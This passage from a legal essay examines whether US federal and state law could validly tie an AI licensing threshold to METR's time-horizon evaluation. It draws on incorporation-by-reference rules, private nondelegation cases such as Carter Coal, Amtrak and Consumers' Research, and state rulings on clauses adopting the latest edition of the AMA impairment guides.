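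When the Office of the Federal Register rewrote part 51 in 1982, it limited each incorporation to the edition that the Director had approved. The same paragraph, 51.1(f), appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) and continues, "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The wording was unchanged in FindLaw's *§ 1.51.1 Policy*, a January 2025 copy of the rule. According to the eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?*, a page in the government's online version of the Code, as of 13 August 2026 title 1 had last been amended in December 2022, so the restriction to one edition was still in force.

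Another reason for the restriction, besides fair notice and the worry about delegation, is that an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and let people comment before it changes the law. If a regulation automatically adopted each new edition of a private standard, the law would change without that step. In 2011, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gave this as one of its reasons for not referring to "the latest editions" of private standards.

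Part 51 binds agencies but not Congress. The Director approves documents for the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains agencies' rules, and has no say over statutes. Congress has used both dated references and references that include later revisions. The drug law follows the Pharmacopeia through its revisions. A 2008 toy safety law named a dated edition of a private standard, ASTM F963-07, and set up a separate procedure for later editions. Part 51 doesn't bind state legislatures or local councils either, which is why Baltimore County could adopt "the latest editions" of its generator standards.

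### The preference for private standards and the cost of fixed editions

While the Office of the Federal Register was tightening its procedures, other parts of the federal government were telling agencies to adopt more outside standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 directed the Secretary of Labor to adopt national consensus standards as workplace rules, except where doing so would not improve safety or health. In 1976, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, first proposed what became Circular A-119. Under the circular, all agencies are to prefer voluntary consensus standards to standards the government writes for itself. Congress put part of this policy into statute with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995.

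Both the 1995 Act and the circular make exceptions where using a private standard would be unlawful or impractical. The 1998 text of the circular requires an agency that uses its own standard instead of an existing consensus standard to explain the decision to OMB. It also requires regulations to give the date of issue of any standard they refer to. Agencies were therefore under pressure to adopt private standards, and had to keep their references to each one up to date. By January 2012, a government database listed 9,475 records of standards incorporated into federal regulations. Three people on the Director's staff were responsible for approving every incorporation.

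In 2012, OSHA's crane rules still referred to standards from the 1960s. In a 2009 notice about combustible dust, the agency wrote that the standards it incorporates "quickly become out of date" and that employers then have trouble complying because the old documents are hard to obtain. Manufacturers also usually build to the newest standard, so a construction company may be unable to buy a crane that meets the edition in the regulation. Bremer points out that the newer crane is probably safer.

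Updating a reference usually requires a full rulemaking with public comment, even if the agency wants to change only the year of the edition. OSHA has to follow additional procedures, and any agency has to weigh the work against more urgent business. Agencies can sometimes use quicker procedures, but these also have limits.

In the meantime, officials work around the outdated editions. OSHA can classify an employer's use of a newer edition as a "de minimis" violation, one with no direct or immediate bearing on safety, but the employer still receives a notice of violation, possibly for using the only equipment on the market. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer edition if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as effective as equipment that meets the old one. Other agencies don't enforce the outdated requirement. These workarounds are sensible, but they recreate some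 of what the Director objected to in 1979, because officials accept an edition other than the one named in the Code.

It is unclear how common the problem is. Bremer's evidence comes largely from interviews at 12 agencies and examples in their regulations. This is good evidence that agencies struggle with updating, but it doesn't establish what share of those 9,475 records were out of date. An old reference can also be harmless. Private organisations often revise standards on a fixed schedule, and a new edition may change little or weaken a requirement the agency wants to keep.

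Bremer did this research for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. In December 2011, the Conference adopted Recommendation 2011-5, which listed updating as one of three main difficulties with incorporation, along with public access and the procedural and drafting requirements. The Conference encouraged agencies to copy the approaches that had worked best elsewhere.

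Bremer recommends that agency staff take part in writing the private standards, so that they can anticipate and influence revisions. Staff of the federal energy regulator do this with the North American Energy Standards Board, which has also revised its standards in response to the regulator's orders. Bremer advises against moving references into non-binding guidance because, although guidance is easier to update, an agency may have trouble penalising anyone for ignoring it. Bremer also opposes lifting the ban on dynamic references and would rather have Congress create a shorter procedure for updating static ones.

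The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) revised part 51 but did little about outdated editions. It responded to a petition asking the Office to approve only documents that anyone could read online for free. The Office replied that it had no authority to require this and that doing so could force agencies to write their own standards. Instead, since January 2015, the preambles of both the proposed and final rules have had to summarise each document the agency wants to incorporate and explain how people can get it.

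METR's method would make the updating problem worse. A crane standard from the 1960s is dated but still usefully describes a safe crane, whereas Time Horizon 1.1 became unreliable for the strongest models within four months. If an agency took a year to adopt it, which would not be unusual for a contested rule, METR would have moved on to longer tasks before the agency finished.

### The example clause as an agency rule

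Suppose Congress told an agency to license powerful AI systems and left the details to the agency, which then wanted to issue the example clause as a regulation. If it used wording A, the dated reference, the agency would first summarise the method in the preamble to its proposed rule and explain there how developers and other interested people could see it. Otherwise, the Director would send the document back.

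For the final rule, the agency would send the Director a written request, a draft of the rule and a copy of the METR document at least 20 working days before it wanted to publish. The Director has to answer within 20 working days of receiving everything, according to the eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?*. The rule would have to use the words "incorporated by reference", make clear that the document is a requirement, and tell readers where to find a copy. It would also have to give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. Wording A has only the date and edition, but the agency could easily add most of the rest.

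Deciding which document to file would be harder. METR's January announcement describes what changed in Time Horizon 1.1, but the full method also depends on the original research paper, the code, the tasks and the Inspect testing software. The Director's staff do not check whether an incorporated document relies on others, and they leave agencies to decide what to do if it does. OSHA met this problem in a private standard on combustible dust, which required compliance with 36 other standards, and those referred to still more. If an agency filed a METR document that mentioned Inspect without a version number, its dated reference to that document would include an undated reference to Inspect.

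METR also wrote its documents to report research, so they describe what METR did rather than what a developer must do. Bremer warns that agencies have had trouble enforcing standards that use "should" where a regulation needs "shall". An agency adopting METR's documents would probably have to write the instructions itself, including who runs the test, how many attempts the model gets and who chooses the software around it. METR's lack of a formal consensus process would not rule the documents out. The Federal Aviation Administration incorporates aircraft manufacturers' service manuals almost daily, and manufacturers don't develop those by consensus either.

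Filing would preserve the text that had legal force, because the Office of the Federal Register keeps a copy of each approved document, which later goes to the National Archives as a permanent record. If METR edited its website without changing the version number, as it did in March 2026, anyone could still consult the approved text. But the March correction would have no legal effect until the agency amended its rule. Agencies can fix small errors in their regulations without public comment, but a change that could decide who needs a licence would be hard to present as one.

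The Director would refuse wording B because "METR's current version" gives no title, date or edition, and the agency could not file a copy of a version METR had not written yet. Even if the Director approved it by mistake, 51.1(f) would limit the incorporation to the version on file, so wording B would work like wording A. If Congress put wording B in the statute, the Director would have no role, and a developer could challenge the clause only under the Constitution.

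## Federal limits on giving public power to private bodies, 1936 to 2026

No federal agency could adopt wording B, which refers to METR's current version, but Congress could put it in a statute. A developer challenging that statute would rely mainly on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may take part in governing only if a public agency can overrule it. The ordinary nondelegation doctrine, with its "intelligible principle" test, concerns power that Congress gives to agencies. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute under either doctrine since 1936. Lower courts have, including in a case about performance metrics that an interested company had helped to write.

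### Coal producers and the agency that could refuse them

In the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan traced the private doctrine to two cases about coal. The first concerned a 1935 law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for the others. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal agreed on maximum hours with unions representing more than half of the miners, their agreement bound the rest of the industry. Minimum wages were set in a similar way within each district, and companies that refused to join the scheme paid a heavy tax.

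In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court described a law that let coal producers bind other companies as "delegation in its most obnoxious form". It objected that the producers were private and that their interests often conflicted with those of the companies they could bind. The Court did not say whether either objection alone would have been enough to invalidate the delegation. METR is private but sells no AI systems, so only the first objection clearly applies to it.

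Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices to an agency, which could approve, reject or change them. Coal companies still had an interest in the prices and still drafted them, but the Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's "authority and surveillance" and the agency could reject their proposals.

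### Why a law may follow a state's future crimes

*United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), unlike the two coal cases, concerned a statute that automatically adopts text written later. Congress mostly borrows the surrounding state's criminal laws for military bases and other federal land. In 1948, it switched from adopting state crimes as they stood on a fixed date to adopting whatever state law was in force when the offence took place. Prosecutors used the 1948 Act to charge Sharpnack with sex offences at an air force base in Texas. The Texas law in question dated from 1950, so nobody in Congress could have read it before voting on the Act.

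The Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead. It described the Act as a "deliberate continuing adoption" of laws that states had made for their own people, and pointed out that Congress could exclude any of them at any time. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that Congress must decide for itself what is a federal crime.

A lawyer defending wording B would cite *Sharpnack*, since Congress could also repeal the clause if it disliked a METR revision. But state legislators answer to voters who live under the same criminal law, which gives some protection to a defendant on a federal base next door. METR doesn't answer to voters, and its method binds nobody until Congress gives it legal force. The Court also relied on a practical reason for copying state law, which was to keep the rules on a base in line with those of the surrounding state. *Sharpnack* therefore shows that a reference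 to future text can be constitutional, but not that a private organisation may write that text.

### Amtrak's punctuality metrics

The Amtrak litigation is closer to the example clause. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, runs most of its trains on tracks that belong to freight companies, which must give passenger trains preference. In 2008 Congress tried to make that duty easier to enforce. It told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly develop metrics and standards for punctuality and service. If they could not agree, an arbitrator could decide. Congress set one threshold itself. If a train's on-time performance averaged below 80% for two quarters in a row, another agency, the Surface Transportation Board, could investigate and make a freight railroad at fault pay damages, including to Amtrak.

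Congress had chosen the percentage and left others to decide how to measure performance, much as the example clause sets N and leaves the measuring to METR. The freight railroads' trade association sued and won in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2013. The railroad agency could not issue metrics that Amtrak opposed unless an arbitrator sided with the agency, so Amtrak was the agency's equal, not its subordinate. The government argued that the metrics alone imposed no penalties, but the court treated them as regulation because they gave practical force to the freight railroads' general duty.

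The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether its reasoning was right for a private company. It held that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, since the government owned most of its stock, chose most of its board and closely supervised its work. METR could not rely on that holding, because it has no comparable ties to the government. The 2013 reasoning remains influential. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, that the analysis "remains sound" even though the judgment was set aside.

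When the Amtrak case returned to the appeals court in Washington, the court ruled against the law again in 2016, this time mainly on due-process grounds. The court now treated Amtrak as a public body, but Amtrak was also a business that competed with freight railroads for time on the tracks. The court held that Congress could not give a self-interested competitor power to regulate its rivals. This objection depends on the regulator's interests, not on whether the regulator is public or private.

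A due-process challenge to METR would be weak on the known facts. Anthropic could review and edit one METR summary of its own model. A rival might reasonably dislike that, but editing such a summary is very different from writing rules for competitors. If an AI company ran the evaluator, or could veto its choice of tasks, the Amtrak ruling would be a serious problem.

In 2018 the appeals court removed the arbitration provision and let the rest of the law stand. The railroad agency could now refuse any metric Amtrak wanted, and nobody could overrule it. The Surface Transportation Board had tried to write its own definition of "on-time performance", but another appeals court ruled in 2017 that Congress had not given it that authority. For a while the statute had an 80% threshold but no valid way to measure whether it was met. A licensing law could end up in the same position if a court struck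 down only its reference to METR.

### A private administrator whose numbers need approval

*Consumers' Research* also concerned figures from a private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company. Telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the company projects the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the projected expenses by the projected revenue to set the share of projected revenue that each carrier pays, which was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022.

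The group Consumers' Research argued that the company was in effect setting a charge on the industry. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and will reconsider any of its decisions from scratch. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC what an unclear rule means. Justice Kagan described adding up revenue as "just doing arithmetic". Projecting expenses takes more judgment, but FCC rules already determine who gets subsidies and how to calculate them.

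The challengers replied that the FCC rubber-stamped the projections. Kagan answered that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given", and that this was enough. If an agency rarely changes a figure, the reason may be that it discusses the figure informally beforehand, or that its rules leave little to argue about. An agency could probably meet Kagan's test even if it approved every METR revision after only a short review.

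Such approval makes a public official responsible for the number and gives a company an official decision to contest, though critics can fairly object that it may be an empty formality. Wording B provides for no approval, so the government could stop a revision only by changing the statute. METR also settles its own unclear cases, such as whether a model solved a task or exploited the scoring, while the FCC's administrator must refer unclear cases to the FCC.

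The Court also rejected an argument that two doubtful delegations can be unconstitutional together even if neither is alone. A developer could not combine a weak complaint about the guidance Congress gave the licensing agency with a weak complaint about METR's role, because one of them would have to succeed on its own.

### The horseracing cases

Lower courts have since tested the doctrine in a dispute over horseracing regulation. In 2020 Congress recognised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping, medication and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to the Authority's horseshoe rules, the FTC replied that it had no power to second-guess those rules.

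The Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2022 that this made the private body superior to the agency. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's review of the litigation, all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it, even though the Authority still writes the first draft of the rules.

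The challengers had also complained that a bad rule might bind people before the FTC could change it. Duncan answered that no rule takes effect without FTC approval, and that the FTC could postpone effective dates to give itself more time. Wording B gives no agency either power.

The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, search premises, demand records, impose fines and sue for court orders, while the FTC reviews sanctions after the Authority imposes them. Two weeks after a ban on one substance began, the Authority's investigators found two buckets of it that a veterinarian had left in a trailer. The Authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban from practice. An administrative law judge agreed, and the FTC declined to review the case.

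The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement system because the FTC could use its rulemaking power to control how the Authority enforces the law. In 2024, the Eighth Circuit agreed, but the Fifth Circuit took the opposite view. In June 2025, the Supreme Court sent all three cases back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*. In the Sixth Circuit's case, the Supreme Court first had to reverse its refusal, a year earlier, to hear the challengers' appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Oklahoma v. United States*.

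*Consumers' Research* did not settle the disagreement. The Sixth Circuit reaffirmed its position on 17 December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions again on 11 June 2026. The Fifth Circuit then put its ruling on hold, so the law remained in effect in most of the circuit. The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision by July.

The Fifth Circuit is more persuasive about lawsuits, because the statute lets the Authority sue without consulting the FTC before or afterwards. It is less persuasive about fines, which the FTC can review from scratch. Duncan also argued more broadly that when Congress has assigned a power to a private body, an agency cannot reassign it by writing a rule. If wording B were the law, the licensing agency could announce that it would review METR's new versions before they counted, but a court following the Fifth Circuit would probably say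 that the agency was rewriting the statute. The Sixth Circuit's approach might not save the clause either, since it relied on the FTC's express power to change the Authority's rules.

The Supreme Court may resolve the split. In May, Drummond, West and colleagues (2026) filed *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* for Oklahoma and other challengers, asking the Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The justices' clerk gave the other side until 28 August to respond, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). On that day, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) described the Authority in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. By the end of August, the justices had not said whether they would take the case. A decision about searches and fines would affect METR only indirectly, because METR would not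 enforce anything under the example clause. But it could change how much control an agency needs over a private partner.

### Whether a time horizon is a fact or a rule

In *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, Larkin, a legal scholar at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a more general case against laws that change whenever someone else revises the rules they refer to. Larkin attacks the Lacey Act of 1900, which makes it a federal crime to import animals or plants in violation of a foreign country's law. Foreign governments, which Americans did not elect and cannot vote out, can therefore change what counts as a crime in the United States. Larkin also argues that criminal law should be fixed and precise, and that people should be able to find and understand it.

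The objection about accountability also applies to METR, though the one about foreign sovereignty does not. If a developer needs a licence because of a new task suite, it can complain to Congress, but members may truthfully say that they never considered the new tasks.

A defender of wording B can reply that a time horizon is a fact about a model, and that laws often depend on facts. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1813 when it upheld trade restrictions whose revival depended on the President's finding about the conduct of Britain and France. In 1892 it upheld a tariff law that depended on whether the President found other countries' duties unreasonable. It said a legislature may let someone "determine some fact or state of things" on which the law depends. On this argument, Congress writes the rule when it chooses N, and METR only reports which side of N a model falls on.

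In the 1813 and 1892 cases, the President, a public official, determined the fact. But the reply has some support where private people are involved. In 1939, the Court upheld a law under which the Secretary of Agriculture could require inspections at a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. Congress had made its own rule depend on the growers' approval, and the growers didn't write the inspection rules.

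One way to test the reply is to ask why a model's figure changes when the model itself hasn't. If a developer retrains a model and its horizon rises from seven hours to nine, METR has found a new fact. The March 2026 correction also fits the reply well, because METR only corrected its calculation, as an engineer might fix a radar gun that reads too high.

The new tasks in January 2026 fit it badly, because competent evaluators would not all choose the same set of tasks. A suite with more cybersecurity tasks and fewer machine learning tasks would give different horizons, and neither suite would be wrong. Leaving out METR's public tasks was enough to lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon below an eight-hour threshold.

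Whoever chooses the tasks therefore partly decides whom the law covers. The Amtrak metrics also combined facts with choices. A train's arrival time in Chicago is a fact, but someone has to decide how late it can be and still count as on time, and whether stops along the way matter. The 2013 court treated the power to make such choices as regulatory power.

As the defender could point out, METR has so far chosen tasks to keep its measurements useful, with no thought of licences, and this makes abuse less likely. But in the private delegation cases the courts looked mainly at who controlled the result, so good motives would not make up for the missing agency. A better defence is that METR is trying to estimate one underlying ability and that each new suite samples it better. This would be convincing if the statute defined that ability independently of METR's tasks, but the example clause defines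 the horizon by reference to METR's version, so a new version changes the definition.

### The example clause in a federal statute

Wording A would very probably survive a delegation challenge, because Congress would have adopted a method that already existed. Running the tests still takes judgment, including the choice of software around the model, but this resembles the expense projections in *Consumers' Research*, which a private company made within rules that somebody else had set. The clause also requires only measurement "under" TH1.1, so the licensing agency could run the test itself or reject a result that METR got wrong. A developer would have a better argument if the agency treated METR's figure as final.

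Wording B would probably fail as written, at least if a company sued after new tasks had pushed an unchanged model over the threshold. METR would have changed the company's legal position without any agency's approval. The chance that the clause would fail might be roughly two in three, but the precedents don't support a more exact estimate.

The outcome is uncertain. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a statute may follow a private organisation's changing measurement, and the drug law still follows the Pharmacopeia. In 1908 the Court upheld a law that had let the American Railway Association, a private body, choose the standard height of freight-car couplings. That case is only a partial precedent for METR, because the association was to choose the height once, within 90 days, while wording B would let METR choose again whenever it liked.

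A court might also avoid the constitutional question by reading the clause narrowly. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court repeated that judges should, if possible, read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional. "METR's current version" could mean the version that was current when Congress passed the law. The Ohio Supreme Court read that state's drug law this way. Wording B would then be upheld, but with the same meaning as wording A, and developers who had followed METR's updates for years would learn that only the old version had been legally binding.

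## State courts on clauses that adopt the latest edition, 1970 to 2023

States have passed much of American AI law, so a time-horizon clause might well appear in a state statute before a federal one. A developer could then challenge it under the state's constitution, which state judges need not interpret the way the US Supreme Court interprets the federal one. Several state courts have struck down laws that adopted whatever an outside body might publish next. One of those laws, from Pennsylvania, closely resembled wording B, which refers to METR's current version.

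Most states put few limits on delegation to agencies. Postell and May (2022), in *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines*, count only ten that seriously limit it, and courts even in those ten rarely strike down a law. Older surveys had counted 18 or 20. But adopting outside texts and relying on private bodies raise separate questions, and some states that otherwise allow broad delegation are strict about them. In 1978 Arizona's supreme court struck down a welfare law because it used definitions of fraud that agencies could later change. In 1980 the Kansas Supreme Court rejected a rule that pharmacists must have graduated from a college accredited by a private organisation. In 1995 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a law that tied a wage rate to the US Department of Labor's figure. METR would also supply only a figure, but an Oklahoma court might still reject the clause.

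State and federal courts have disagreed about similar schemes. In 1939 the US Supreme Court accepted a scheme that let tobacco growers vote on inspections, but in 2013 Louisiana's supreme court struck down statutes that let rice growers vote on a charge to pay for marketing rice.

### A benefits threshold on a private scale

Under a section that the legislature added to Pennsylvania's workplace injury law in 1996, a worker who had received total disability benefits for 104 weeks had to see a doctor, who rated the lasting damage as a percentage. The doctor had to follow "the most recent edition" of the *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, published by the American Medical Association (AMA), a private association of doctors. A worker rated at 50% or more kept total disability benefits. A worker with a lower rating moved to partial disability benefits, which stop after 500 weeks,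 or about nine and a half years.

Mary Ann Protz injured her knee in 2007 while working for a school district. In 2011, a doctor examined her at the employer's request and rated her impairment at 10% under the Sixth Edition of the AMA's impairment guides. The Fourth Edition was the latest when the legislature passed the law. Protz argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally let the AMA decide how to measure impairment, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court agreed in June 2017.

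A change of edition can greatly alter a worker's rating. In a 2026 study for the Texas workers' compensation regulator, Luintel and Hinojosa had reviewers take 363 old cases rated under the Fourth Edition and rate them again under the 2024 text of the Sixth. The average rating fell from 5.4% to 3.8%, with ratings falling in 59% of cases and rising in 30%. The number of cases rated at 15% or more, which Texas requires for one further benefit, fell from 22 to 12. The reviewers had only paper records made for the old edition, which may have kept some of the new ratings low. Individual ratings can change far more than the average. In *Hill v. American Medical Response* (2018), decided by the Supreme Court of Oklahoma, one doctor rated a paramedic's shoulder injury at 31.8% under the Fifth Edition and 8% under the Sixth.

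The choice of edition probably didn't change Protz's own result, since her knee rating would have had to be five times as high under the Fourth to reach 50%. The court struck down the law anyway, because it considered what the AMA was free to do and not only what it had done. A developer might therefore be able to challenge wording B before a METR revision pushes its model over the threshold, though it would still have to show that the clause affected it.

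### The court's reasons and the dissent

Pennsylvania's legislature may let others carry out a law if it makes the basic policy choices itself and sets standards that guide and restrain them. Justice David Wecht, writing for five of the seven justices, found that the legislature had given the AMA no policy to follow and no limits. WorkCompWriter's *Pennsylvania High Court Strikes Down Use of "Most Recent" AMA Guides* (2017) recounts his reasoning that the AMA could write a formula that put nearly every worker above 50%, or almost none. It could also revise the book "once every ten years or once every ten weeks". Rare revisions would leave the law behind medical knowledge, and constant ones would cause administrative problems.

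Wecht also objected that the law did not provide for public hearings or comments, and that nobody in government could discipline or remove the doctors who wrote the book. The AMA's private status made the court more suspicious, but Wecht wrote that the law would have failed even if the AMA had been a government body. So Pennsylvania's legislature could not make wording B valid just by replacing METR with a government testing institute.

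The employer had pointed out that an independent, practising doctor carried out each rating. Wecht answered that this did not restrain the AMA, because the doctor had to follow the AMA's book. The same reasoning would apply to a state that hired an independent laboratory to run METR's tests.

The court also refused to save part of the law. A lower court had sent the case back for a new rating under the Fourth Edition, as if the legislature had meant the edition that existed when it passed the law. The supreme court held that "most recent" meant most recent at the time of the examination, noting that other parts of the same Act named the Fourth Edition. It could not delete the phrase either, because the section made no sense without it. The court therefore struck down the whole rating procedure. If a legislature cited a dated METR version in one part of a licensing law and "METR's current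 version" in another, a court would find it equally hard to read the second phrase as a fixed reference.

In *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)*, Chief Justice Thomas Saylor (2017) agreed with the result but limited the objection to laws without "some sort of ongoing legislative or administrative review or oversight". That leaves room for a clause under which an official approves each new version.

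Justice Max Baer (2017) dissented alone in *Protz, M. v. WCAB (Derry SD) Apl of*. He argued that the legislature made its policy choice when it decided that an independent doctor should rate each worker by the best current medical standard. He relied on a 1996 ruling in which New Mexico's supreme court upheld the same kind of clause. That court thought it impractical for legislators to write medical standards, and said that freezing the standard would make ratings less accurate. Baer also warned that many other Pennsylvania statutes followed current outside standards and might now be invalid.

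Baer is right that using the latest science is itself a policy that a legislature can deliberately choose. But that only explains why a legislature would want good revisions, not who would stop a bad one. Under the Pennsylvania law, a bad revision would have had legal force until the legislature passed another statute.

### The repair of 2018

Sixteen months later, on 24 October 2018, Pennsylvania restored the rating procedure with Act 111. The act specifies the "Sixth Edition, second printing" and lowers the threshold from 50% to 35%. The Sixth Edition tends to produce lower ratings than the Fourth, so the lower threshold would offset at least part of the change for workers. A legislature that moved a licensing clause from TH1.1 to a later METR version would likewise need to reconsider N, because the same number of hours may cover different models when the set of tasks changes.

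Naming the printing proved wise. WorkCompWriter's *Opinion Mondays* (2020) reported that the AMA had decided to update the Sixth Edition continuously instead of producing a seventh. The AMA revised eight chapters between 2021 and 2024, so "the Sixth Edition" now refers to several different texts. The Pennsylvania Medical Society told doctors in *AMA Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment 6th edition* (2021) that they still had to use the April 2009 printing. A clause that named only "Time Horizon 1.1" would be ambiguous in the same way, because METR kept that version number after its March 2026 correction.

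Unions challenged Act 111 as another delegation to the AMA. In 2019 the Commonwealth Court, which hears appeals in these cases, ruled that the legislature had adopted an existing text as its own and had delegated nothing. The state supreme court affirmed in a brief order in 2020. Injured workers kept suing, and since 2022 the Commonwealth Court has refused to reconsider its position in dozens of unreported decisions. In the newest decision, *Sherri M. Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service* (31 August 2026), Judge Patricia McCullough rejected the argument that a fixed edition is unconstitutional because it may become obsolete.

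Connelly injured a wrist in January 1994, before Pennsylvania had any impairment ratings, and got a 5% rating in 2023. The court allowed this because the examination came after Act 111 took effect, and because workers have no vested right to keep their benefits unchanged. On similar reasoning, a repaired licensing law might apply to a model already on the market. Applying a fixed text also still took considerable judgment. The doctor thought the book's table for Connelly's pain syndrome understated the injury and used its nerve ratings instead, which gave a higher figure.

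When many states use fixed references, they end up using different editions. In 2020 WorkCompWriter counted 14 states that used the Sixth Edition, ten that used the Fifth, six that used the Fourth and two that used a revision of the Third. The other 18 had their own systems. Texas was still using the Fourth Edition, published in 1993, when Luintel and Hinojosa made their comparison. If states adopted METR's versions in the same way, one model could have several legally valid time horizons at once, and could need a licence in some states but not in others because the states had named different versions.

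### How closely a time-horizon threshold fits

In both clauses the legislature chooses a number, 50% in Pennsylvania and N hours in the example, and a private organisation maintains the scale. Neither clause specifies how the organisation must build the scale, requires it to hear from the people affected, or lets an official stop a revision. A new version of the scale can also move an unchanged case across the threshold, as TH1.1 would have done to GPT-5 with a threshold of three hours.

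A clause adopting METR's latest method looks worse than one adopting the AMA's latest edition in two respects. First, the AMA published the Fourth Edition in 1993 and the Sixth in 2008, whereas METR corrected TH1.1 about five weeks after releasing it. Wecht raised revision every ten weeks only as a hypothetical, but METR has already revised its figures faster than that. Second, METR usually runs its own tests, so the same private body would both set the scale and place a particular model on it. The AMA wrote the book but did not examine Protz. A state could reduce this second problem by having someone else take the measurements.

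Two other differences between METR and the AMA favour METR. The example clause fixes the success rate at 50%, so METR could not switch to 80% horizons and still measure what the clause describes. This restrains METR a little, though it can still choose the tasks. METR has also had no licences to consider so far, while the AMA advertises that more than 40 states rely on its book and knows that a revised chapter will change some workers' benefits.

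The comparison with medical guides fails most clearly on Pennsylvania's repair. An old edition of a medical guide stays usable because human bodies change little. A doctor could rate Connelly's 1994 injury in 2023 with a book printed in 2009, and nobody offered medical evidence that the calculation was wrong. AI systems change much faster. The same repair would make a licensing clause constitutionally safe, but the evaluation it adopts could stop distinguishing the strongest models within months, as TH1.1 did.

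### Courts that upheld or narrowed such laws

A year after *Protz*, Oklahoma's supreme court upheld a law that required doctors to use the "current edition" of the AMA's book. WorkCompWriter's *Oklahoma High Court OKs Use of Current Edition of AMA Guides* (2018) argues that the two rulings only appear to conflict. The Sixth Edition already existed when Oklahoma's legislature passed its law, so the court could treat the legislature as having chosen that edition. WorkCompWriter concludes that later AMA changes would have no effect in Oklahoma. According to midpage's *Hill v. American Medical Response* (2018), a database entry on the Oklahoma case, North Dakota's supreme court did something similar in 1997. It read "current edition" as the edition current when the legislature acted, to avoid an unconstitutional delegation. New Mexico's 1996 ruling supports wording B much better than either of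 these, because it accepted future revisions.

The Kansas case about the same book raised a different objection. Howard Johnson, a delivery driver who injured his neck, argued that the new ratings were too low to compensate workers for losing the right to sue their employers. According to the Kansas Court of Appeals, the legislature in 2013 replaced the Fourth Edition with the Sixth for injuries from 2015 onwards, so the law referred to a fixed edition rather than future ones. Johnson got a rating of 6%. Business Insurance's *Kansas ruling declares part of comp reform package unconstitutional* reported that it would have been 19 percentage points higher under the previous edition.

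An appeals court accepted that argument in 2018, but the Kansas Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2021. MVP Law's *Kansas Supreme Court Holds AMA Guides, Sixth Edition Constitutional* explains that the judges read the Sixth Edition as a guideline and held that competent medical evidence must always prove the percentage of impairment. The appeals court applied that rule in 2022, when it sent back a rating that seemed to rest on the Guides alone.

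A licensing agency could treat METR's figure in the same way, as evidence the developer may challenge with other evidence. METR would then have much less power over the outcome, but a developer could no longer tell from a published number whether it needed a licence. The example clause would also need new wording, because "as measured under" leaves little room for other evidence.

California has gone further in letting an outside body change people's legal duties. Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer. The state's list must include certain substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer identifies as carcinogens. The agency is part of the World Health Organization, is based in France and receives money from 25 governments. In 2015, 17 scientists it had selected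 classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans.

California's own experts had reviewed glyphosate in 1997 and 2007 and found no evidence that it caused cancer. But the state office that keeps the list said the law required it to list the chemical, and it refused to consider comments on the quality of the international agency's evidence. Monsanto sued, arguing among other things that California had unlawfully delegated its authority to a foreign body not accountable to Californians. The California Court of Appeal rejected all of Monsanto's claims in *Monsanto Company v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018), and the state supreme court declined to hear the case. California's test for delegation, as summarised in midpage's *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018), is whether the lawmaker has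 settled the fundamental policy and provided adequate safeguards.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks California Supreme Court to Rein in Controversial Prop 65 Listing* (2018) complained that companies had no meaningful chance to comment. The criticism is fair, because a state office that is not allowed to look at the evidence cannot correct a mistake in it. Even so, the ruling helps a defender of wording B, because California allowed a list to grow automatically, against the earlier judgment of its own scientists.

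California's constitution forbids a ballot measure to name a private corporation "to perform any function or to have any power or duty". Monsanto lost on this point because the cancer agency was not a private corporation. That reasoning would not protect METR, a private non-profit, because the state supreme court held in 1989 that the ban covers non-profits. An initiative that enacted the example clause could therefore violate the ban by naming METR, though a court might find that a dated reference gives METR no function. The ban does not apply to a statute that the legislature passes itself.

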